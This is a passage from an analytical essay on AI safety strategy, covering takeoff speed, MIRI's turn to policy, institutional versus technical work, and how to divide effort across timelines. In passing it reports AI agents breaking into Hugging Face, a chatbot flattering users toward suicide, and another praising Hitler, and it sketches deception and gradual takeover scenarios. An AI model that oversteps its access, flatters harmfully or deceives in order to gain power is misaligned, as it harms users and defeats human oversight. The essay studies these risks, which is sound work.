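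Treating all fast takeoffs as a single world can also mislead. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen objects to distinguishing fast from slow takeoff at all. Under one common definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Larsen thinks that line is arbitrary and sees no reason to consider the worlds on each side of it separately. A 5% chance of survival could mean that every fast takeoff is very hard to survive but not impossible, or that alignment is easy in one fast takeoff out of twenty, where nearly everyone survives, and impossible in the other nineteen. In the second case, extra work achieves almost nothing in any fast takeoff, and the weight on fast takeoff should be about a hundredth of the figure above.

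The calculation measures the effect of work in log odds, but its goal is still to raise the ordinary probability of survival. Someone who maximized the average log odds across the two worlds would weight them 70 to 30 in favor of the fast takeoff, the opposite result. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post showed why average log odds are a bad goal. A gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives it 0.55% overall, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the gamble has worse average log odds, so someone maximizing them would choose the certain 0.5%, and might even avoid learning facts that would make the estimate more extreme. Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a short-term guide for people near the bottom of the curve who expect many more chances to improve their position, much as a gambler does better by staking a fraction of the bankroll on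 each bet. He agreed that probability is what counts in the long run.

### Institutional outs and technical outs

In the example, concentrating on the slow takeoff favors institutional work because governments then have time to act. Believing that alignment is too hard to solve in time also favors institutional work, regardless of takeoff speed, because the ways to delay or prevent the dangerous systems are mostly institutional.

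But the outs in a slow takeoff could be technical. Researchers might make good use of the extra years while companies and governments did little with them. If technical work scored 3 in the slow takeoff and institutional work scored 1, the reverse of the earlier assumption, the best technical share in the example would be 93% instead of 35%. Giving more weight to the slow takeoff therefore doesn't determine which kind of work would help in it.

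A slow takeoff might also offer fewer good opportunities than this argument assumes. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated around 2045 and takeoff is probably slower than it would be if automation came sooner. The safety community would have had twenty more years to learn and save money, but it might have few great opportunities to spend that money if the field had become crowded or the leading developers were in China.

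A fast takeoff could have technical outs as well. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, written in early 2025, sets out a plan for Magma, an imaginary AI developer close to the frontier. Magma expects AI to automate AI research within three years and thinks vastly superhuman AI could follow within a year. It finds an immediate shutdown less attractive because it doesn't know how hard safety will be. If safety turns out to be only moderately hard, a developer with good methods ready might get through even a takeoff too fast for any legislature to respond to.

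*FAQ*, an August 2026 essay defending the selection or editing of genes to make future children more intelligent, argues that outs are scarce and that this is one of them, though it is neither alignment research nor policy. Smarter people might solve alignment or find another way to avoid extinction. The essay concedes that such work would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. It compares pausing AI development without making progress on a lasting solution to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. It also argues that if there is only one long-term out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. On this view, an institutional out is incomplete, because someone still has to do the work that the delay makes possible.

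### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI moved from technical to institutional work. From 2013 it focused on the mathematical theory of how intelligent agents reason, and in 2017 it started a research program that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 it announced that the newer program had largely failed. According to MIRI (2024), it scaled back its plans for alignment research over the next two years while it reconsidered its strategy.

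In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its top priorities, ahead of research. Its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It had previously put more hope in alignment than in stopping AI, because the obstacles to such an agreement were so obvious. MIRI said it changed its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had become more hopeful about public communication. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* magazine, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, had the most traffic on the magazine's site for a week. MIRI's staff were surprised by how reasonably the public and policymakers responded. They still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan they knew of looked even less likely to work.

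Ladish recommends that a losing player choose the least unlikely plan. Neither of MIRI's reasons was about takeoff speed, though. MIRI chose an institutional out after changing its view of how people would react, without first deciding that takeoff would be slow. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median expectation was nine years until AGI, which leaves some time for diplomacy, but that is also a timeline, not an estimate of takeoff speed.

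When the forum user Roko asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team answered that it was continuing some alignment research, though much less than before, and had a new technical governance team. That team's agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It favors building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, which could later lead to a halt.

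Some people thought MIRI was giving up what it did best. When MIRI announced the change, one person at the institute dissented on record. This person supported a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. The dissenter also expected more from influencing decision makers at AI laboratories and building agreement among scientists than from major regulation in the next one to three years. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

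Later events haven't settled the disagreement. The AI company heads' September 2026 call for a slowdown makes an institutional out look more plausible than it did in 2022, but nothing shows how far MIRI's work contributed. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that they want to cooperate on governing AI. The memo addresses one of the plan's weakest points, because a halt would fail if a country with leading developers didn't join.

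### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky's post warns against a way of thinking that is easy to confuse with playing to your outs. Someone learns that a plan works only if some unlikely thing is true, reasons that everyone is doomed otherwise, and decides to act as though it were true. They then do the same with the next unwelcome fact. After three such assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being right, the plan applies to only 2.7% of possible worlds (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and the planner may not have kept count. Yudkowsky wrote that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

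He also gave two practical reasons for doubt. The first was that in a field as hard as alignment, plans work less often than they seem likely to. He guessed that a scheme that looked certain to him might have a 50% chance of working, and that one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. The second was that desperate schemes tend to do harm, because they attract people who answer every objection by saying that we are all doomed otherwise. Another reader of Ladish's post explained that a plan built on one assumption can reduce the chance of survival in all the worlds where the assumption is false, and that the damage is worse when different groups commit to different assumptions. For example, a plan that raises survival by 20 percentage points in 2.7% of worlds gains 0.54 points overall. If it lowers survival by a little over half a point in the other 97.3%, it does more harm than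 good.

The calculation with two takeoffs avoids this mistake because it keeps the fast takeoff in the sum at its full 70% probability and still gives it about a third of the weight. Dropping the fast takeoff would be a mistake, for example by supporting a policy that helps in a slow takeoff without asking what it would do in a fast one. A government project to build advanced AI under public control might be a good idea if takeoff takes decades but dangerous if it takes months. Planning for a favorable case can still be useful if the planner clearly labels it as one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario in which America makes only good choices, partly as a standard for judging real proposals.

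Ladish agreed with the warning but distinguished comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right. Any successful plan will probably need several such things, and it is reasonable to work on one even if the others look unlikely. The probabilities multiply as before, so if survival needs three things, each with a 30% chance, the total is 2.7%, and doubling the chance of any one of them raises it to 5.4%. Someone working on a necessary part tries to raise that low total, whereas Yudkowsky's planner stops thinking about it.

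### When nobody knows all the outs

The most common objection in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* was that Magic players know which cards are in their deck, but nobody has such a list for AI. People who play to the outs they can think of may be destroying others they haven't noticed. One reader added that an out in a card game can simply be that the next few turns go less badly than the player expects. If so, ordinary good play beats a gamble on one card. A fast takeoff could likewise prove more survivable than people now believe, and then those who stopped working on it because it seemed hopeless would have made a serious mistake.

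Ladish answered that finding real outs is most of the work, and that a player who has none should look for them instead of settling for the nearest substitute. In 2022 Ladish didn't know of any outs but had ideas about what they might require and was working on those. This reply meets the objection but weakens the original idea because, as a critic pointed out, the talk of outs adds little if the advice comes down to learning more about the game. The idea is still useful to a funder, who can pay for the search, for example by funding exploratory research on alignment or studies of which international agreements countries could verify.

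Others worried about how people would act on the slogan. One imagined a hundred people following it without shared leadership and working at cross-purposes. That is a real possibility when some see the out in a careful company staying at the frontier and others see it in stopping every company. Another reader pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people with rash plans could outweigh the good. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but thought that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people, and a government or a large company with a rash plan would be far more competent.

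Ladish's larger worry was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation. Ladish admitted not knowing how common this was.

One commenter preferred a comparison with programmers who don't know where the bugs are and so tidy the whole codebase. MIRI similarly describes its own approach as trying many unusual things that each have a small chance of working. Tidying favors work that would help under many assumptions. For example, safety tests that outsiders can run would be useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, to a regulator, and to countries checking whether others were keeping an agreement.

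## The case for putting institutions first

People who would give most of the effort to institutions have two separate reasons. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society over decades, which gives laws and organisations time to adapt. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist joining the Harvard Kennedy School as a professor of public policy, thinks most of the danger comes from the people and companies that control AI, whatever the speed of takeoff. Someone who expects a fast takeoff has to reject the first reason but could still accept the second.

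### Why AI's effects may lag behind its abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the products companies build with them and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes much longer because people have to change their habits, firms have to reorganise work and regulators have to decide what to allow. Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

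The same lag has been observed in AI. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since, but trying a tool is different from reorganising work around it.

The lag is longer where mistakes do more harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests and then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Safety requirements also slow learning. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, mastered its games in hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar loop of practice and improvement, because each round had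 to be safe enough for real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect harms and benefits to come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. Slow adoption is a slow takeoff if takeoff is measured by how much of the economy's work AI does, but if it is measured by AI's abilities, takeoff could be over in months while offices and hospitals had barely changed. Institutions would then have time only if the new systems did nothing important until somebody adopted them.

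The argument is weakest on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no organisation gives a system power over important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, they argue, the owner would shut it down and redesign it. They treat deception, where a system behaves well only until it has power, as an engineering problem that AI itself can help to solve. That may be right for systems that wait for permission. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without waiting to be adopted there, and slow adoption does not restrain a system that can do that.

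By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were taking seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They announced STABL, a nonprofit laboratory that will study what holds back AI's effects on society. They criticised both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly every disease soon, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but want to know how to make drug testing faster.

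The argument depends on institutions having time to adapt, but each bottleneck that reformers remove makes AI's effects arrive sooner and leaves other institutions less of that time. Reformers could try to remove bottlenecks only for beneficial uses, but they would have to distinguish these from dangerous uses in advance.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prioritize resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They doubt that developers can make a model safe against misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email, for example, could be marketing or part of a scam. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the scam whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar defenses to help against an AI system that acts against its developers'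 wishes.

They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers and funding research on risks
- setting up specific defenses, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
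- spreading power more widely, through competition, open release of models and several regulators instead of one

They expect the first three to help whatever happens to AI. Spreading power could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they recommend doing it cautiously anyway while staying ready to change course. The ability to change course is limited, because nobody can recall an openly released model. In a slow takeoff, governments could at least stop further releases once the danger became clear, but in a fast one they might find out too late.

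Narayanan and Kapoor also reject multiplying the probability of each scenario by the value of preparing for it. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can compute odds, but AI risk has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and forecasts of it often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions were wrong. The first three groups meet that standard, but spreading power does not. Anyone who recommends open releases while knowing they could backfire must be relying on a probability estimate, stated or not, that superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, to justify the risk.

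### The origins of the sociotechnical argument

Casper's reason for favoring institutions has older roots. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, started from the idea, held by scholars of science and technology for four decades, that every technological system is political. It concluded that keeping such a system safe requires public deliberation and the continuing participation of citizens.

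*AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) is an editorial in *Science* by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's present and future dangers. The editorial appeared in July, when money was starting to reach AI safety. The British government had put £100 million into a new taskforce, and large AI companies were reportedly investing in the field while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products.

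That November Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), a report from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes how it brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability in AI. Afterwards Lazar told Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power. He was arguing for doing both kinds of work together, which supports a fairly even split more than one tilted toward institutions.

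### Casper's argument

Casper objects to the question people in AI safety keep asking each other, "What are your timelines?", because it suggests a critical moment at which humanity either succeeds or fails. He expects a series of developments with no final test. If humanity survives the arrival of transformative AI, either the technology will spread or one coalition will control it worldwide. Casper thinks it will spread, as nuclear weapons did after the 1940s, and that some of its developers will then almost inevitably be reckless or malicious.

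Casper argues that technical alignment would be enough for safety only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe could come from the combined effects of many systems and decisions. He compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have very nearly solved the technical problem there, since reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war because of its institutions. He therefore wants the AI safety community to concentrate on building government capacity, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

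In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Casper put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 5 to 10%. He expects the yearly risk to rise for a while and then decline gradually, without a high peak. The 1960s were an especially dangerous time for nuclear war, he said, but surviving them did not end the danger.

How the risk is spread over time affects which institutions are worth building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries a 0.1% risk of extinction every year for a century, or about 9.5% in total. An institution that halves the risk for the whole century removes about 4.6 percentage points, and one that halves it for only the first ten years removes about half a point. If nearly all the risk fell in the first decade, the two would be almost equally valuable. On Casper's view, durable institutions such as courts and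 regulators are therefore worth more than emergency bodies.

Casper gave Shapira three examples of failures that he thinks support his view. A ChatGPT model flattered users so heavily that it sometimes encouraged suicide. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, and it later let users make nude images of real people. Casper said that by the end of 2023, researchers understood these problems well enough to prevent them. For every catastrophe that a careful developer could not have foreseen, he expects 10 or 100 that come from people who ignore known precautions or intend harm.

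He also compared two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April with filtered training data and many other safeguards, and Casper has found no sign that any online community regularly used it to make fake sexual images. In August, another developer openly released Stable Diffusion, which was about as capable and whose training data included a lot of pornography. Such images are now easy to make. OpenAI's caution did little to make the world safer, because a less careful developer soon released a similar model.

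These cases are good evidence about systems whose mistakes people can correct afterwards, but weaker evidence about much more powerful AI. If some failures appear only in systems far more capable than today's chatbots, a record of chatbot failures can't show how common they will be. Shapira thought the main disagreement with Casper was about whether humanity will get to retry after a serious mistake. Casper agreed that he expects the world to be more forgiving than Shapira does, but said his claim about who causes catastrophes doesn't depend on that.

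### The critics' replies

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied under Casper's post that people can follow good safety practices only if somebody has invented them. His example was biosafety level 4, the strictest set of precautions for handling dangerous viruses. Byrnes complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was studying potential pandemic viruses under the much weaker level 2, but he did not conclude that inventing level 4 had been a waste. He wanted some people to make level 4 equipment cheap and easy to use, and others to persuade laboratories to use it or to give up the most dangerous research. He thinks that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate precautions and make sure the relevant people follow them. He expects every part of this to be very hard.

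Byrnes's second option succeeds only if adequate precautions exist and everyone who matters follows them. Its chance of success is the product of those two probabilities, so raising the smaller one by a given amount helps more. If the probabilities are 90% and 20%, the chance of success is 18%. Raising the 20% to 30% adds nine percentage points, while raising the 90% to 100% adds two. If the two probabilities were reversed, technical work would be the better use of effort.

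Casper thinks the precautions are the easier part. He answered that he was glad level 4 exists and was not arguing against alignment solutions, but that the leading companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. He also said current alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough. Byrnes called that a coherent position but strongly disagreed, because he expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. Much of their dispute is about how hard the technical problem is, which evidence about institutions can't settle.

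Casper has since gone further, telling Shapira that he would press a button to halt research on making superintelligent systems do what their creators want, although he also supports a pause in AI development. He would still allow research that removes dangerous abilities from models, which is part of his own work. His reason for the halt is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who suggested that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use by making steam power cheaper. Similarly, alignment research could make powerful AI seem safer, so that companies build and release more of it.

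Alignment work would increase total risk only if it led companies to release enough additional systems. If it halved the danger of each release, they would have to make more than twice as many releases. They might well do that with chatbots. But if companies are going to build superintelligence anyway because it is profitable, halting alignment research would only make each system more dangerous.

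Another critic under Casper's post argued that if humanity can control or align AI much more capable than people, it could use that AI to solve many of the coordination problems that now look permanent. The critic expected a pivotal period of at most a few decades, which is a long time for institutional work but does not match Casper's "neverending" struggle. Casper first read this as a prediction that a small regime would take over from ordinary institutions, which he thought unlikely. The critic replied that smarter people and systems could solve coordination problems without such a regime, and that future technology would force governments to change, as the internet and democracy had. Casper apologised for implying that the critic wanted humanity to lose control, but did not answer the argument about better coordination. If the critic is right, institutions need to be good enough to keep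 society stable until better ones are possible, which is a smaller task than Casper's.

### Why a slow takeoff could still end badly

Casper thinks slow change could also be dangerous. He told Shapira that people may be losing power gradually, over decades or perhaps a century, as AI takes over more tasks and power becomes more concentrated.

A more pessimistic argument grants many of the assumptions that make a slow takeoff look safe. Suppose that early AI systems are fairly kind to people, that researchers learn a lot from systems near human level, and that good defenses catch systems trying to improve themselves out of control. But nobody has fully solved alignment, and no single authority governs the AI systems that exist by then. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, so a single lineage that seeks to expand is enough to start a competition for resources. There is plenty for everyone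 at first, but once the solar system's unused resources run out, the systems that compete hardest have an advantage. They also think and act hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. Most humans might then die out between about ten and eighty years after the takeoff, or have to change themselves beyond recognition to keep up. Industrial empires took land from weaker peoples without superhuman intelligence, and a small group of people with obedient AI could do the same.

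This is a long chain of guesses, and the AI systems might see the danger and agree to prevent it. People who prefer to solve problems as they appear can also point to the first industrial steam engines. Nobody watching one in 1712 could have planned a safe path through electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet, and a powerful government that tried might have done great harm. But someone who can't plan that far ahead also has little reason to be confident that a slow takeoff will end well.

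If the pessimistic argument is right, technical work is more valuable in a slow takeoff than it would otherwise be, because someone has to solve the hard parts of alignment before less friendly systems dominate. In the worked example, this could more than double the share of effort that should go to technical work for someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely.

Slow progress can also make people careless. Each release that causes no disaster makes the next warning sound alarmist, even though twenty releases that each have a 1% chance of catastrophe together have an 18% chance. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had a clear moment to check whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they did. If Casper is right that AI has no deciding moment, developers may never reach an obvious point to stop and ask whether the next step is safe.

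### What survives a fast takeoff

If AI became far more capable than humans within months and could act without people first adopting it, Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for putting institutions first would fail. Some of the policies they recommend could still help. Experts already in government and warning systems already running would be useful in a crisis, unlike a law still in committee. Some of this preparation might not work in practice, and openly released models could make the crisis worse.

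Casper's diagnosis holds up better. He told Shapira that even if AI destroyed humanity quickly, the cause would be foreseeable, and he expects the culprit to be a reckless group, not the most careful company. But many of his remedies take effect after harm has happened. He compares managing AI to fighting crime, which society can't eliminate but can keep under control. That approach works only if society survives each failure. Taxes and liability rules could slow companies down before they cause harm, but only if governments adopted them before takeoff began.

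Casper also wants to slow AI development, by a factor of ten if he could decide for the whole world. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few developers, because they think concentrating it creates single points of failure. Both sides put institutions first, but they would therefore give nearly opposite advice to a government that expected a fast takeoff.

Casper's doubts about alignment work can change the best division of effort more than his hopes for institutions. If he is right that more technical work would achieve little, and both coefficients for technical work in the worked example fall to a third of their earlier values, the best technical share at an 80% chance of a fast takeoff drops from 87% to 43%. This happens even though institutional work still achieves little in the fast world. If Byrnes is right that alignment is far from solved, there is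 no reason to lower the coefficients.

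## The case for spreading effort across scenarios

Nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, when advanced AI will arrive or how fast it will then improve. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, therefore thinks people in AI safety should divide the plausible scenarios among themselves rather than bet on one. He argued this in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, and again that July in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin. Both are about timelines. Most of the reasoning also applies to takeoff speed, but some of the numbers change.

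### A wide range of dates

Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most AI safety work has to pay off before it is reached. His median date is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100.

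Ord thinks everyone should have a wide range of dates for when advanced AI might arrive. Well-informed people from several fields still disagree, and when two experts disagree, each should expect the other to have the better picture about half the time. Many forecasters known for a particular date also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting AI soon. In the forecast that Ord's essay uses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance of it by then. By American presidential term, the chances were 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. On that forecast, a planner who prepared only for the likeliest term would have almost a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

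Wiblin was nervous about relying on these ranges. Forecasters like Kokotajlo have modeled rapid progress in much more detail than slow progress, so the late end of their forecasts may reflect little more than their awareness that they could be wrong. It may also include cases where a war stops AI development, which would call for different preparations than a technical obstacle would. Ord didn't think the forecasters had wars much in mind. He said that for most purposes the important date is when the systems will exist, whatever delays them, because alignment researchers have until then to finish.

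Takeoff speed affects when AI reaches Ord's threshold of being able to take over the world, because that ability comes late in a takeoff. Suppose two people both see a 20% chance of human-level AI within five years. The one who expects takeoff to last six months should put the chance of reaching Ord's threshold within five years at a little under 20%, while the one who expects it to last eight years should put it near zero.

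### The discount for finishing too late

Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, which reduces the value of a slow project such as a book by only 20%. In its written summary of the interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), 80,000 Hours allows for a loss of up to 50% and points out that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for that loss.

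A slow project with a chance d of finishing too late is a better choice than the best quick project if its value, when finished in time, would be more than 1/(1 − d) times as great. The last column of the table is for the case where quick work does three times as much good as it otherwise would, because so few people are preparing for an early arrival.

| Chance of finishing too late | How many times better the slow project must be | The same, if neglect triples the value of quick work |
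|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 15 |

How neglected a scenario is can matter more than the discount. Ord's essay mentions this, and when Wiblin read out Greenblatt's case for focusing on short timelines, Ord said he had perhaps concentrated too much on the discount.

Ord thinks that tenfold differences between projects are fairly common, and his evidence is mostly work that he and people he knows have done. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Allan Dafoe talked to him about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord had to ask what it meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he is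 now very glad he wrote it. These projects all succeeded, and a fair estimate of the multiplier also has to include the many movements that nobody joined.

His overall guess is more cautious than the examples. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he thinks it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, and that otherwise the person should switch to something quicker.

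A project that isn't finished in time may still be worth something. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI researchers could continue a half-finished line of alignment research, and that without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. If a project keeps 30% of its value when unfinished, a 20% chance of being late lowers its expected value by 14% instead of 20%. Technical research benefits more from this than most institutional work does, since an AI system can't easily take over someone's government career partway through.

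### Regret

Ord suspects that people avoid slow projects partly because they can imagine the regret. He pictures himself three and a half years into a new book, with the publisher typesetting it, when transformative AI arrives. He would feel awful, but the decision to write the book could still have been right, because it had an 80% chance of being in time. He told Wiblin that no textbook on rationality recommends making decisions by asking whether you might end up feeling like a "chump."

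People regret missing an opportunity less when nobody prepared for it, because they can't see what they lost. Ord's example is the work of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose team is looking for a fundamentally different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. Wiblin said the project would feel a little irrelevant if Anthropic succeeded with self-improving AI next year. But governments might instead become willing, years from now, to delay superintelligence. If Bengio's team had a credible alternative by then, governments could delay and still expect to enjoy the technology's benefits safely. Without one, they would have to choose between taking the risk and giving up the benefits, and might decide against a delay.

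Expected value is a better guide than regret, but slow projects can still all fail for the same reason. If a hundred people start five-year projects and advanced AI arrives in three years, all hundred will finish too late. Adding more slow projects doesn't protect against an early arrival, so the field also needs people whose work will be useful sooner.

### Specialists in a shared portfolio

Ord told Wiblin that it made more sense for different people to specialise than for each person to look for work that would be useful on every timeline. He says nobody knows whether AI safety is in a sprint or a marathon. He thinks people who can do valuable work now should keep doing it, and people with a rare chance to build something much larger over eight years should take it. He also thinks a few people should look at the field as a whole and steer those with equally good options toward whichever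 side has too few people.

Governments can't specialise in this way, because they are responsible for every plausible case. Ord compares them to a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

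In his reply to Greenblatt, Ord agreed with nearly every point but said that they don't apply to everyone. A safety theorist who plans for a distant date may drift into unproductive theory. Someone starting a government career, with perhaps a 50% chance of a senior position on AI by 2035, has concrete goals the whole way up. Ord had been frustrated by the advice that everybody should do only work that is useful within a year. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go quite that far, and Ord accepted that people who say such things may just want to nudge a field that moves too slowly. He also thinks governments make a bigger mistake by giving far too little attention to an early arrival of advanced AI.

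Slow projects also need to suit the world as it will be when they finish. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only about nine years ago, and another nine years could bring new technology, new leading companies and new governments. Ord, who favors a moratorium on superintelligence, thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and that national or international projects may replace companies at the frontier. He therefore advises people who plan for later dates to rely less on today's politics, be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge, and avoid predictions that would discredit them if AI took longer. A long takeoff would also give politics time to change, so the same advice applies to people who expect one.

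Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees about specialisation. People at frontier AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. Delaney then lists reasons for the field as a whole to lean one way or the other. Besides neglect, there are three reasons to lean toward earlier dates:

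- It is easier to predict who will build advanced AI and how.
- If the overall danger is low, most of it probably comes from unusually early arrivals.
- It is easier to move from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round, although some long-term work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end.

The reasons to lean toward later dates include playing to your outs, and four others:

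- Many people in the field are young and will have more influence later.
- Some work, such as certain international agreements, has to happen in sequence.
- A later American government may be more open to AI safety rules than the Trump administration.
- The best possible futures may need more time to prepare for, though China is also more likely to lead by then, and Delaney counts that against them.

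Optimists have reason to focus on early dates, because that is where they see the most danger. Pessimists have reason to focus on late ones, because playing to your outs means working on the scenarios where success is still possible. Both conclusions follow from the log-odds calculation, in which extra work does the most good where the chance of survival is near 50%. An optimist expects a chance that low only if AI arrives unusually early, and a pessimist expects one that high only if it arrives unusually late.

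Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on shorter timelines are a bit stronger and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast. That is around 2033 on Ord's figures (20% by 2031 and 50% by 2038) and soon after 2028 on the Kokotajlo forecast in Ord's essay. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines.

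### What leverage does to the weights

The forum user tlevin (2026) calculated such weights in a post subtitled *Why you might want to DIAL in to short timelines*. The post is about when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be before or after any particular level of capability. Greenblatt had endorsed placing roughly 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin then assumed that work aimed at the years before 2029 does three times as much good as work aimed at 2029–2036, and work aimed at the years after 2036 a third as much. After this adjustment, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the weight. tlevin took the multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, and says they may be totally wrong.

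tlevin's example is a two-year master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and then makes someone 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Going by importance alone, the student gives up 15 points of impact and gains 40% of 45 points, which is 18, so the degree is worth taking. With the leverage weights, the student gives up 44 points and gains 17. The decision is very sensitive to the multiplier, because the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 does more than 1.2 times as much good as work in the following eight years.

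### MacAskill and Taylor's estimate

In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared what work could achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is.

The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, defines leverage in a footnote. Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V the value of the future if there is no takeover, where 0 is the value of a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. P₀ and V₀ are the figures if the person deciding takes some baseline action, such as doing nothing. P₁ and V₁ are the figures if they make the best use of their resources. Then:

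Leverage = P₁V₁ − P₀V₀ = (P₁ − P₀)V₀ + P₁(V₁ − V₀)

MacAskill and Taylor define takeover impact as (P₁ − P₀)V₀, the reduction in the risk of a takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Trajectory impact, P₁(V₁ − V₀), is the improvement in futures without a takeover, for example from preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI.

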